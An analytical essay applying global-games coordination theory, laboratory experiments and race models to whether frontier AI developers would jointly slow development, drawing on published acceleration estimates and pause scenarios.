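Errors average out across many small developers only if the errors are independent. If every developer relies on the same published evaluation and it understates the danger, they all make the same mistake.

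Suppose very many small developers have a cost ratio of 0.4 and share a common error with a standard deviation of 0.1, in addition to tiny individual errors. Their cutoff is still 0.60, because the common error doesn't affect how a developer's signal ranks among the others. But it does change their chance of success near the cutoff. At a required share of 0.55, they would be certain to succeed with independent errors, but they succeed only 69% of the time with the common error. At 0.65, the common error raises their chance of success from zero to 31%. A shared evaluation therefore doesn't change how cautious small developers are on average, but it makes them all err in the same direction at the same time.

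To coordinate with the other developers, a large developer has to know what they believe, including their mistakes, so it also matters whether it shares those mistakes. Suppose a leader has 30% of the frontier and is much better informed than the others, so that θ* is 0.72 with independent errors. If the small developers share an error that the leader can't see, they act as one block, and the leader can't predict what they will do, however well it knows the truth. θ* then falls back to 0.60. If the leader reads the same evaluation and makes the same mistake, it can predict them again, and θ* returns to 0.72 as the errors shrink.

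This is an argument for publishing evaluations instead of passing them privately among a few companies. But the argument holds only if the companies still interpret a published evaluation slightly differently. When they all rely mainly on the same public evidence, a single outcome is no longer guaranteed. Bannier (2003, *Privacy or Publicity*) points out that public disclosures also serve as a focal point for people's beliefs about one another.

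### What laboratories and outsiders know

In the model, developers receive signals about θ, which describes how dangerous the present pace is and how much of the frontier must slow before slowing helps. θ is the same for all developers, but a laboratory mostly knows about its own progress. If AI tools have doubled the speed of its research, that is partly evidence about θ, because the same tools could speed up its rivals. It is also partly a private fact about the laboratory's position, which affects what it would lose by slowing. The argument for a single outcome needs evidence about θ.

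The most detailed public evidence about one laboratory comes from METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems and risks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. So even Anthropic, which knows far more than outsiders about its own pace, may misjudge it by a large margin.

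Part of the dispute is about computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli models the rate of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. To double that rate, effective labour would have to grow about 3.5 times if compute stayed fixed, but would only have to double if compute also doubled. After counting the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

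The answer affects one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

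Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. On 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements may be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can contribute a lot to a new model without making research as a whole faster. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. A rival that has only these two statements can't tell whether either explanation is right.

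It is also unclear how to interpret Google DeepMind's October finding and METR's estimate for Anthropic together. If both measure how much today's AI can speed up research anywhere, they conflict, and at least one has a sizeable error. Both could be accurate if the two companies are progressing at different rates, but then each is weaker evidence about the shared danger.

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasters. Before it appeared, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, which Lifland and colleagues write for, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Afterwards, all the project's members expected it in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Either outsiders had known very little about what was happening inside the lab, or they gave one uncertain estimate too much weight. Cotra and Tadepalli started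 from the same assessment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the assessment's main finding to the general public the day it came out. When people who all rely on METR agree, they are not confirming its estimate independently, and if METR is wrong, much of the outside world is wrong in the same direction.

The laboratories have begun to share some measurements directly. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published how the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had changed since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means a better model. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026),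 Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

These curves help each company judge how far ahead the others are. They are less useful for judging danger, because loss doesn't measure the effects of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ in how much they speed up research. Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show how well people can control the models, which matters at least as much for θ.

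Governments know less than the laboratories do. The American and British testing centres have measured what particular models, such as Kimi K3, can do, but these tests don't show how quickly a company is building its next model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that would help governments and the public: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a first set of its own figures.

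The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants at every frontier company could eventually know more about θ than any single laboratory. A laboratory can examine its own incidents and experiments in detail, but a group with similar access to several companies could see whether the same warning signs appear in all of them. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies seems able to make that comparison yet. For now, no laboratory clearly understands the common danger much better than the others, so treating any of them as the model's very well-informed leader would be optimistic. With a weight of 30% and a cost ratio of 0.4, it is more cautious to assume an equally informed leader, which gives a θ* of 0.66 rather than 0.72.

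### Whether others believe the leader

A leader with better evidence might tell the others what it has found, but they have to consider whether it would have said the same thing if it had found something different.

Suppose a follower thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is severe, and a leader that knows the truth warns that it is. If the leader would warn only when the danger was severe, the follower becomes certain. If there is a 10% chance that the leader would have warned even when the danger was not severe, the follower's estimate rises to 81%. If that chance is 50%, the estimate rises to only 46%. A leader might give a false warning if a joint slowdown would preserve its lead.

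The companies' actual incentives are mixed. News that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research is a safety warning, but it also gives investors reason to think the company's products may improve quickly. A safety report that finds no acceleration makes restrictions look less urgent, while an interview about rapid progress makes a company look competitive. None of this shows that Anthropic or Google DeepMind misled anyone, but a sceptical rival can find a commercial reason for almost any statement they make about their own pace, and will discount it.

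An outside evaluator can give rivals less reason to discount a warning. In the example with a 50% chance of an unfounded warning, an evaluator that exposed 80% of such warnings would lower that chance to 10%, and a warning that survived the check would raise the follower's estimate from 46% to 81%. METR's arrangement with Anthropic partly provides such a check. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and to state whether its findings depended on it. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so rivals can't check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgement.

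Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, the evidence most likely to convince a rival that AI is accelerating research may also help the rival speed up its own research.

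## Laboratory experiments with large players

The predictions about size, knowledge and visible moves assume that players find the equilibrium exactly. Economists have tested this assumption by paying students to play currency-attack games, in which joining an attack corresponds to joining a slowdown. A few of these experiments include one player much larger than the rest.

### Players of equal size

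Later experiments build on *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), which has no large player and compares groups that had public information with groups that had private information. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2002), describes 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, who played in groups of 15 for 16 rounds and made ten decisions per round. Each decision was between a safe payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option, which paid a prize of 10 to 90 points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The larger the prize, the fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. Everyone saw the exact prize in about half of the sessions, while in the others each student saw a private estimate that could be wrong by up to 10 points.

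Most students used cutoffs, taking the risk above some prize and refusing it below. About 11 of the 15 did so in the first round, and at least 13 did in each of the last four. Over all rounds with first-time players, 92% of strategies fitted a sensible cutoff. The students probably didn't find these cutoffs through the rounds of deletion that the theory uses, because people rarely reason through more than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs. They didn't need to, because a cutoff is also the best reply to almost any reasonable guess about what the others will do.

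The next table converts the average cutoffs into the share of the group that had to join. As with θ*, a higher share means easier coordination. The observed values are averages of the session estimates that Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, lists for the steeper of the two participation rules. (For private information and a safe payment of 50, the summary in those slides gives a different average, apparently a misprint.)

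| Information | Safe payment | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 20 | 64% | 64% |
| Private | 50 | 23% | 38% |
| Public | 20 | 60% | 71% |
| Public | 50 | 27% | 45% |

The students coordinated at least as well as the theory predicts, and somewhat better when they all had the same information. The cutoffs varied between sessions about as much with public information as without it, although in theory public information allows two equilibria and should make the outcome harder to predict. With public information, the students' choices were close to the best reply for someone who expects each of the others to join with a probability of two-thirds. Two longer sessions of 40 rounds did not converge to the predicted cutoff either. Heinemann's explanation is that everyone earned more by staying away from that cutoff.

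No group of 15 settled on a cutoff that required more than 12 people to join. Smaller groups may do better. Heinemann and colleagues summarise earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which pairs reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after coordinating well in an easier game.

### Adding a large player

Taketa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Arikawa (2009), in *Experimental analysis on the role of a large speculator in currency crises*, tested the game with hidden moves. The working-paper version, by Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005), gives the details. Seventy students in Tokyo each played 10 rounds with a large player and 10 without, making five decisions per round. Groups without a large player had ten people holding one unit each, while groups with one had four people holding one unit each and a large player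 holding six, or 60% of the total. Everyone received equally precise private signals, and nobody saw the others' choices until the round was over. The safe option paid a third of the risky option's prize, so the cost ratio was one third.

The paper reports how often people joined, not how often attacks succeeded. Its fitted curves give the signal at which a typical player was equally likely to join or stay out. The table converts these signals into required shares and compares them with the cutoffs that solve the paper's equations.

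| Player | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Small, with no large player in the group | 80% | 56% |
| Small, with a large player in the group | 92% | 71% |
| Large | 94% | 81% |

All players were more cautious than predicted, but the large player was the least cautious. Its presence still raised the small players' cutoff by 15 percentage points, close to the predicted 12, which supports the theory that a large player makes the others more willing to join.

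Adding the large player also cut the group from ten people to five, so the smaller group is another possible explanation for the result. Under the rule for equal players, this reduction alone would raise θ* from 0.70 to 0.80 at this cost ratio. A comparison with five equal players, each holding two units, would have separated the two effects.

The order of play also mattered. For the 40 students who met the large player in the second half, its arrival raised the small players' cutoff by about 20 points. For the 30 who started with a large player, its removal lowered the cutoff by only about 8. Taketa and colleagues conclude that a large speculator's entry has more effect than its exit. If the same held for AI, a leader could join a slowdown, leave it later and still have helped. However, earnings rose in the second half whichever game came second, so practice or, as Arikawa and colleagues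 suggest, earlier winnings may have made everyone bolder. The same team's pilot, *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator* (2005), had only partially supported the theory, and they changed the design before the main experiment.

Cheung and Friedman (2008), in *Speculative Attacks*, let players act, and change their minds, at any moment during 90-second periods. The 12 sessions at the University of California, Santa Cruz had 4 to 11 players each, and 16 of the 84 places went to people who had played before. A typical session had 45 periods, some of which used other games. Players earned 100 points per period by staying out and nothing while attacking, but anyone attacking when the attack succeeded received a bonus of 100. The share required for success started at 110% and fell during the period, usually to between 60% and 90%.

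In six of the 12 sessions, one player sometimes had three or five times the weight of each other player, which gave it between 23% and 45% of the total. OpenAI's 28% share of the five American companies' computing power falls within that range. In those six sessions, attacks succeeded in 127 of the 151 periods with a large player (84%) and in 27 of the 47 periods without one (57%). Across all 12 sessions, attacks succeeded in 55% of the periods without a large player. The statistical evidence that a large player makes attacks more likely to succeed is only moderate, but attacks also came sooner when one was present.

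### Size, information and visibility

Having a large player helped in both experiments, but Cheung and Friedman found no significant extra effect from making it larger. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because raising the player's weight from three to five increased its share of the total by only 10 to 12 percentage points. In the model with hidden moves and equally good information, such an increase raises θ* by about five points at a cost ratio of 0.4. An effect of that size could easily go undetected in an experiment where most attacks already succeed.

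The experiment gave less support to the prediction about information. In 48 periods, only the large player could see the required share, and the others knew this might be so. This advantage made no significant difference to the group's success. The other players may not have thought through what the large player's knowledge implied, and in the theory a well-informed leader has influence because others do this reasoning. However, in the sessions with a large player, people saw either the exact required share or nothing, so those sessions did not reproduce the model's private errors. Cheung and Friedman also looked for Bannier's reversal, in which the effects of size and information depend on what players already believe, and found mixed evidence.

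When 75% of equal players had to attack, the success rate was above 70% if everyone could see both the requirement and the number attacking, but only about 20% if they could see neither. When 95% had to attack, the success rate was below 10% whatever they saw. Players were much more likely to join when the attack was close to succeeding. If both figures were visible and a player's own move would complete the attack, the player joined within the next half-second about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% if seven more people were still needed.

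But the theory also predicts that a large player matters more when the others can see its move, and the experiment did not show this. Cheung and Friedman estimate that a large player shortened the time to success by about 29% when nobody could see how many were attacking, and by only about 6% when everyone could. The difference is only marginally significant. Perhaps a running count of attackers already gave people most of the reassurance that a large player provides. The experiment also did not test a binding first move, because the large player could withdraw at any time, whereas the leader in the model can't reverse its move.

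It is also unclear whether large players attacked earlier or later than the others. Cheung and Friedman conclude that they attacked later, because the attack was on average 3.7 units short of success when a large player joined and 5.3 units short when an ordinary player did. But this measure already counts the joining player's own weight, which automatically lowers the figure for large players. Adding that weight back gives a shortfall of about 6.3 units before an ordinary player joined and between 6.7 and 8.7 units before a large one did, so the figures don't show that large players waited.

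Cheung and Friedman describe an experiment by Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels in which traders moved one after another. Over a wide range of conditions, the same state of the economy sometimes led to a successful attack and sometimes to a failed one. This fits the idea that followers copy early movers, whether or not those early movers attack.

The most relevant result for small groups of unequal players is in Heinemann (2024), *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*. When roles are unequal, a player who assumes that any fraction of the others is equally likely to join will sometimes choose differently from the global game selection. In those games, this rule predicted people's choices better than the selection did.

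The rule can lead the leader to slow alone in the earlier example, where it has half of the frontier and two followers have a quarter each. If the required share is 0.75, the leader slows at any cost ratio below 0.67, because it thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two followers will join. Each follower also thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two of the other developers will join. If only one does, the follower thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the other follower, so it puts the overall chance of success at one half and slows only at ratios below 0.50. At a ratio of 0.6, the leader would slow and neither follower would join. This can't happen in equilibrium, but it is the outcome a leading company has most reason to fear.

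Researchers now also use AI models as the players. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers language models playing prisoner's dilemmas, negotiations and coordination games, and analyses both the agents' private reasoning and their public messages. That approach could help show whether followers join because a leader's move adds weight to the joint action or because it gives them information about the danger. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats the models as players who reason a fixed number of steps about others, which would make them as unlikely as students to work through every round of deleting dominated strategies. There doesn't yet seem to be an experiment in which AI agents play a global game with a large player.

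### From students to companies

The stakes were small, with Cheung and Friedman's players earning about $21 on average for a 90-minute session. When Heinemann and his co-authors raised the stakes so that a single decision could be worth up to €90, people became more cautious. With private information and a safe payment of 20, the cutoff fell from a required share of 64% to about 40%. With public information, it fell from 71% to 55%. Each comparison uses just one high-stakes session. If companies are even more cautious, the results from ordinary sessions overstate how easily they would coordinate.

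Students also learned by repeating the game, and they lost little when an attempt failed. A frontier developer may get only one or two chances to join a slowdown, so the first rounds, in which more students chose inconsistently, are probably a better guide to its behaviour than the last. However, companies have teams of analysts and can talk to each other within the limits of competition law, while most of the students had to decide without communicating.

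The experimenters told everyone the payoffs, whereas no developer knows its own cost ratio precisely, let alone its rivals'. In both experiments with a large player, that role passed from one person to another, so whoever held it had much the same interests as the rest of the group. The large player also had the same payoffs as the others and gained nothing from staying out while they joined. A leading laboratory, however, keeps its position from one decision to the next and may profit when its rivals slow down.

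## When a rival answers a slowdown by catching up

The main objection to the currency analogy is that one developer's slowdown can make its rival less willing to slow. A trader who sells a currency weakens it, which makes selling more attractive to everyone else. A leading developer that slows brings a joint slowdown closer, but it also gives the runner-up a chance to overtake. If that chance is valuable enough, the runner-up has more reason to race, and the two developers' decisions to slow are strategic substitutes instead of complements.

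The benchmark with many small developers needs only one change to include this. Suppose a developer that carries on during a successful slowdown gains v, measured like t as a fraction of the benefit of joint slowing. If the chance of success is p, slowing is worth p − t and carrying on is worth pv. A developer therefore slows only if p is at least t/(1 − v), and

θ* = 1 − t/(1 − v)

With t = 0.4, θ* falls from 0.60 to 0.50 when v is 0.2, and to 0.33 when v is 0.4. When v is 0.6 or more, the temptation to catch up is strong enough that no developer gains by joining even a slowdown that is certain to succeed. Slowing is still a complement when v is 0.6, because a developer loses less by slowing when the others do too. It becomes a substitute only when v is above 1.

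Traders attacking a currency can reduce one another's profits. *Competing to Coordinate* shows that when this happens, even a trader who sees terrible news about the central bank's reserves may no longer be sure to attack, and limiting how many traders can attack may make a collapse more likely.

### How people respond to a rival in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people in a race in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to both preregistered hypotheses, people played no more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%,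 and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks than players who were ahead. This evidence suggests that a leader that slows down would lead its rival to take fewer risks, both by setting an example and by letting the rival close the gap. The danger would come later, when the former leader fell behind and became more likely to take risks itself.

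The effect of position is much less certain than the effect of the opponent's move. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it seems to have applied only to players who had just played safe. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit both developers.

Theory is less encouraging about companies competing for a commercial prize. In the calibrated model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down too, but not all the way to the limit, and their response depends on how the prize is divided. The paper applies the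 same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

### Two firms and a safety threshold that moves

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that react to each other continuously. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the frontier, meaning the higher of the two firms' capabilities, is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, and the risk stays the same or grows as the gap widens.

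A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. The model therefore accounts for the profit a firm loses by letting a rival catch up.

The paper compares a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile, in which a firm that is behind races until it draws level. Under pacing, the leader may race a little further if it gains from doing so, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g and the danger stays at zero.

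In an equilibrium of restraint, the follower still races to catch up, because each step raises its profits and only the frontier creates danger. The leader waits because it expects both firms to keep to the safe pace once they are level. If the follower caught up more slowly, the leader would have to wait longer and might prefer to race on. In this model, then, a rival that races to catch up after the leader slows has not yet rejected the slowdown. It would reject it by continuing to race once level.

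Whether either pattern is an equilibrium depends on the hazard h, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safety threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. Both patterns are equilibria when

(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ h ≤ (1 − g)α

Racing is an equilibrium below this range but not above it, and the reverse is true of permanent joint pacing.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), so joint pacing is better for both only if the hazard exceeds this lower limit. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing gives up more, because the rival's progress hurts it either way and its own profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α. Above the upper limit, even this sacrifice is worthwhile, at least for a while. In the terms of the earlier games, the required share θ is above 1 in the lowest range, achievable by both firms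 together in the middle range, and achievable by the leader alone in the highest.

The middle range of hazards, where a leader wants to slow only if its rival will eventually slow too, has a width of (1 − g)β. This range is wider when the rival's progress hurts the leader more.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example from this range, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and h = 0.9. The leader starts exactly at the safety threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, and slows to speed g until the rival draws level. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader has to resume, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit flow. It would have earned 0.3448 by racing from the start. If the rival instead slows on drawing level, the leader earns about 0.370 by the same formulas. Slowing therefore risks a 1.5% loss for a possible 7% gain, and is worthwhile if the leader thinks the rival is at least 17%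 likely to slow too.

That condition is easy to meet, but only if the initial lead is small and the leader starts at the threshold. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever even in the pacing profile, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the leader exposed to disaster in the meantime. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, the hazard is higher, or firms care more about the future. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

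### Concealed progress

Each firm in the example sees at once whether the other has stopped. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms don't see each other's new models until deployment, and Fudenberg and Koh work out how long that delay can be before pacing fails.

Racing is then an equilibrium whatever the length of the delay. If h is below the lower limit, pacing cannot be sustained, however short the delay. If h is above the upper limit, pacing can be sustained with any delay. If h is between the limits and the hazard never rises above the upper limit, pacing can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than a critical length.

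The longest tolerable delay is very sensitive to the danger. If the hazard h is the same at every distance above safety and the other numbers are as before, raising h from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that limit about seven times as long. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models shorten the actual delay, so they matter most when the firms take the danger seriously but not seriously enough to slow down alone.

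### How long a leader can pause

The size of the lead determines how long a rival needs to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives figures for a scenario with two countries, several of which come from judgements by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

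The follower needs longer than its six-month lag because most of its early progress, 81% in the calibration, comes from copying or learning from the leader. That source dries up as it gets closer. With constant speeds, the time to catch up is

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ

where G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. A follower that depended entirely on its own research would catch up in about six months.

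If the leader stops completely, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. A leader that slows down instead can stay ahead indefinitely, as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the calibration, this takes only about 0.9% of the leader's computing power, compared with 50% at full speed. But a very narrow lead leaves the leader no time to react, and a very slow leader gives an unrestrained follower longer to cause a catastrophe itself.

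The next table gives Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe in either country, including estimates for a slower scientific takeoff. A leader that pauses moves the computing power it saves into safety research, while the follower's safety research continues at its usual, slower rate.

| Policy | 18 months at full speed | 36 months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
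| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

In the faster scenario, a 12-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 29% for a unilateral pause of the same length. A mutual pause helps mainly because it can last longer. In the first year, how the leader uses the time matters far more than whether its rival also pauses. If the leader stops both capability and safety research and uses all its computing power to serve customers, the risk is 71%.

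These figures depend on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the other's systems. If each country's danger instead lasts until it finishes its own programme, the risk is 99% when both race, 94% after the unilateral pause and 79% even after a mutual pause of 24 months. A leader's restraint then does little to reduce the danger from the follower's less careful development, which the model represents by making the follower's safety research only half as productive.

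The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. A rule that slows the leader only when its own monthly risk gets too high reduces the danger from its own programme, but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule takes effect late, when the leader's systems are already very capable, and the follower can then catch up and build equally dangerous ones.

Gan's starting assumptions may overstate the leader's advantage. They imply that the follower's own research is about 13% as fast as the leader's, which is the speed the leader would reach with 1.7% of its computing power. Dan Wang estimates that China has about a seventh of America's computing capacity. If China used it equally well and for the same purposes, its own research would be about 38% as fast as America's under the model's diminishing returns. Gan's results for better-equipped followers suggest that the catch-up time would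 then be about eight months.

A leader that is overtaken during a pause can still win the race. In the main calibration, a follower that secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause passes the waiting leader, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower has nobody left to copy once it is in front, and the leader restarts with three years of additional computing power. A better-equipped follower might keep its new lead.

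### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

Two countries can pause together without changing the gap between them, but their computing power keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster. The clock in Gan's title refers to the time the follower would need to catch up, which falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

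In the example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint and 1.0 from a race. If one country advances secretly and the other never responds, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the second finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1.0. A 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because a cheat can then expect no more than the 2.5 from mutual restraint. As the catch-up time shrinks, keeping that chance at 32% takes more frequent inspections. After month 18.9, the inspections cost more than either country gains from cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring moves this limit to month 31.8, while doubling it means the pause never starts.

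Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain, because the leader's threat to restart has to be believable. If a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart when the follower cheats, and the follower knows it. With the scenario's own risks, an agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, safety research hasn't made a race survivable enough for the threat to work.

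### Two states with unequal chances

A leader may also slow down when it knows that its rival will race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between a moratorium and a race towards superintelligence. Pausing reduces a state's chance of winning, but a state that pauses and still wins has no risk of losing control of its system, compared with a 15% risk for a winner that raced.

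Let C be the cost of losing control, relative to a safe win worth 1. Let W, between 0 and 1, be the advantage of winning over losing, and let P be the leader's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. The laggard pauses alongside a pausing leader if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))P − 1

and pauses even against a racing leader if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)P − 1

The constant B measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and it equals 0.15 divided by the uncertainty about who will win. The leader has the same two thresholds with 1 − P in place of P. This table shows the values of C they imply when the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (0.1).

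| Leader's chance of winning (P) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | Below 2.8 | 2.8–4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4–3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states can end up in either equilibrium over a wide range of costs. A moderate lead narrows that range from both ends. When the lead is large, the leader pauses unilaterally, because it will probably win anyway and the main danger it can remove is the one it creates itself. The laggard then races because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. With these numbers, it becomes possible once P is above 79%.

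In this case the laggard would race whether or not the leader paused. With P at 88%, it would pause alongside a racing leader only at costs above 16.4, and alongside a pausing leader at costs above 3.6. The leader's pause makes the laggard more willing to pause, but the cost here is too low for it to do so. Slowing can therefore lose the lead even when the two decisions are complements.

The thresholds fall if winning matters less. At parity, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which a mutual pause becomes possible from 1.6 to 0.8. The thresholds are also only as reliable as the 15% risk estimate, which Roussel and colleagues take from surveys of researchers. The game ends when one state wins, so it leaves out the danger from a loser that carries on, which greatly affected Gan's results.

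### When one developer's slowing replaces another's

Slowing is a substitute if one developer's restraint already removes much of the danger and any developer that carries on can take over the position of the one that slowed. The usual argument for a single outcome can then fail, because a developer that becomes more willing to slow makes the others less willing. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) points to an example by Morris and Shin in which no unique outcome remains.

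Inequality between players can leave a game with only one equilibrium. Harrison and Jara-Moroni (2021) prove this in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* for players whose payoffs differ in a way everyone knows, as the errors in players' information shrink. Each player has its own cutoff, and the differences in payoffs determine the order of the cutoffs. An earlier version, *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* (Harrison, 2003), gives the condition this requires, which is that the ranges where a player's best choice doesn't depend on the others must overlap in sequence, so that at least one player always has such a choice.

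In an example with two developers, let d be both the level of danger and the benefit a developer gets from slowing alone. The first developer loses 3 by slowing, and the second loses 5. If the other has already slowed, the benefit of slowing is 4 lower, because it adds less safety and gives up the chance to take the other's place.

- Below 3, neither slows.
- Between 3 and 5, the second developer certainly races, so the first slows.
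- Between 5 and 7, either could slow alone if both knew d exactly, and each would prefer the other to do it.
- Between 7 and 9, the first slows whatever the second does, so the second races.
- Above 9, both slow.

The outcome is ambiguous only in the middle range. On both sides of that range, the first developer slows and the second races, and small private errors extend this outcome inwards until it covers the whole range. Risk dominance selects the same outcome, because the first developer would lose more by abandoning this arrangement than the second would by abandoning the reverse, in which the first races and the second slows. The second would also lose more by joining a slowdown the first had begun than the first would by joining one the second had begun.

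The developer that gains most on balance from slowing therefore slows first, and the others wait for much stronger evidence. The second developer would slow at a danger of 5 if the first were absent, but with the first present it waits until the danger reaches 9. Between 5 and 9, the first developer's slowdown replaces the second's instead of adding to it.

The developer that slows down could be one with few debts or one whose managers fear a catastrophe more than their competitors do. It need not be the largest or the most advanced. A developer that publicly commits to caution could permanently become the one that slows down, because its rivals would then count on it to do so.

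Hoffmann and Sabarwal extend the method to groups in which some players respond to restraint with restraint and others take advantage of it, a mix that is probably closer to the AI industry. Their condition for a single outcome becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows, so five companies with mixed motives are harder to predict than two.

### When the others follow

When a leader slows, a rival will slow too if it prefers a safe joint pace to being in front and had kept racing because it feared slowing alone. In the benchmark, this means v is below 1 − t. The rival won't slow if it would race in any case, like the laggard in the two-state model, or if it is content to leave the slowing to the leader.

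An irreversible slowdown by the leader works best when the rival only doubts whether enough others will join, even apart from any evidence of danger the slowdown reveals. If the rival would like to overtake, the leader needs to be able to resume, because the prospect of a renewed race gives the rival a reason to stop once it has caught up. The leader also has to see what the rival is doing in time to respond, and it can't be so afraid of a race that nobody believes it would restart one.

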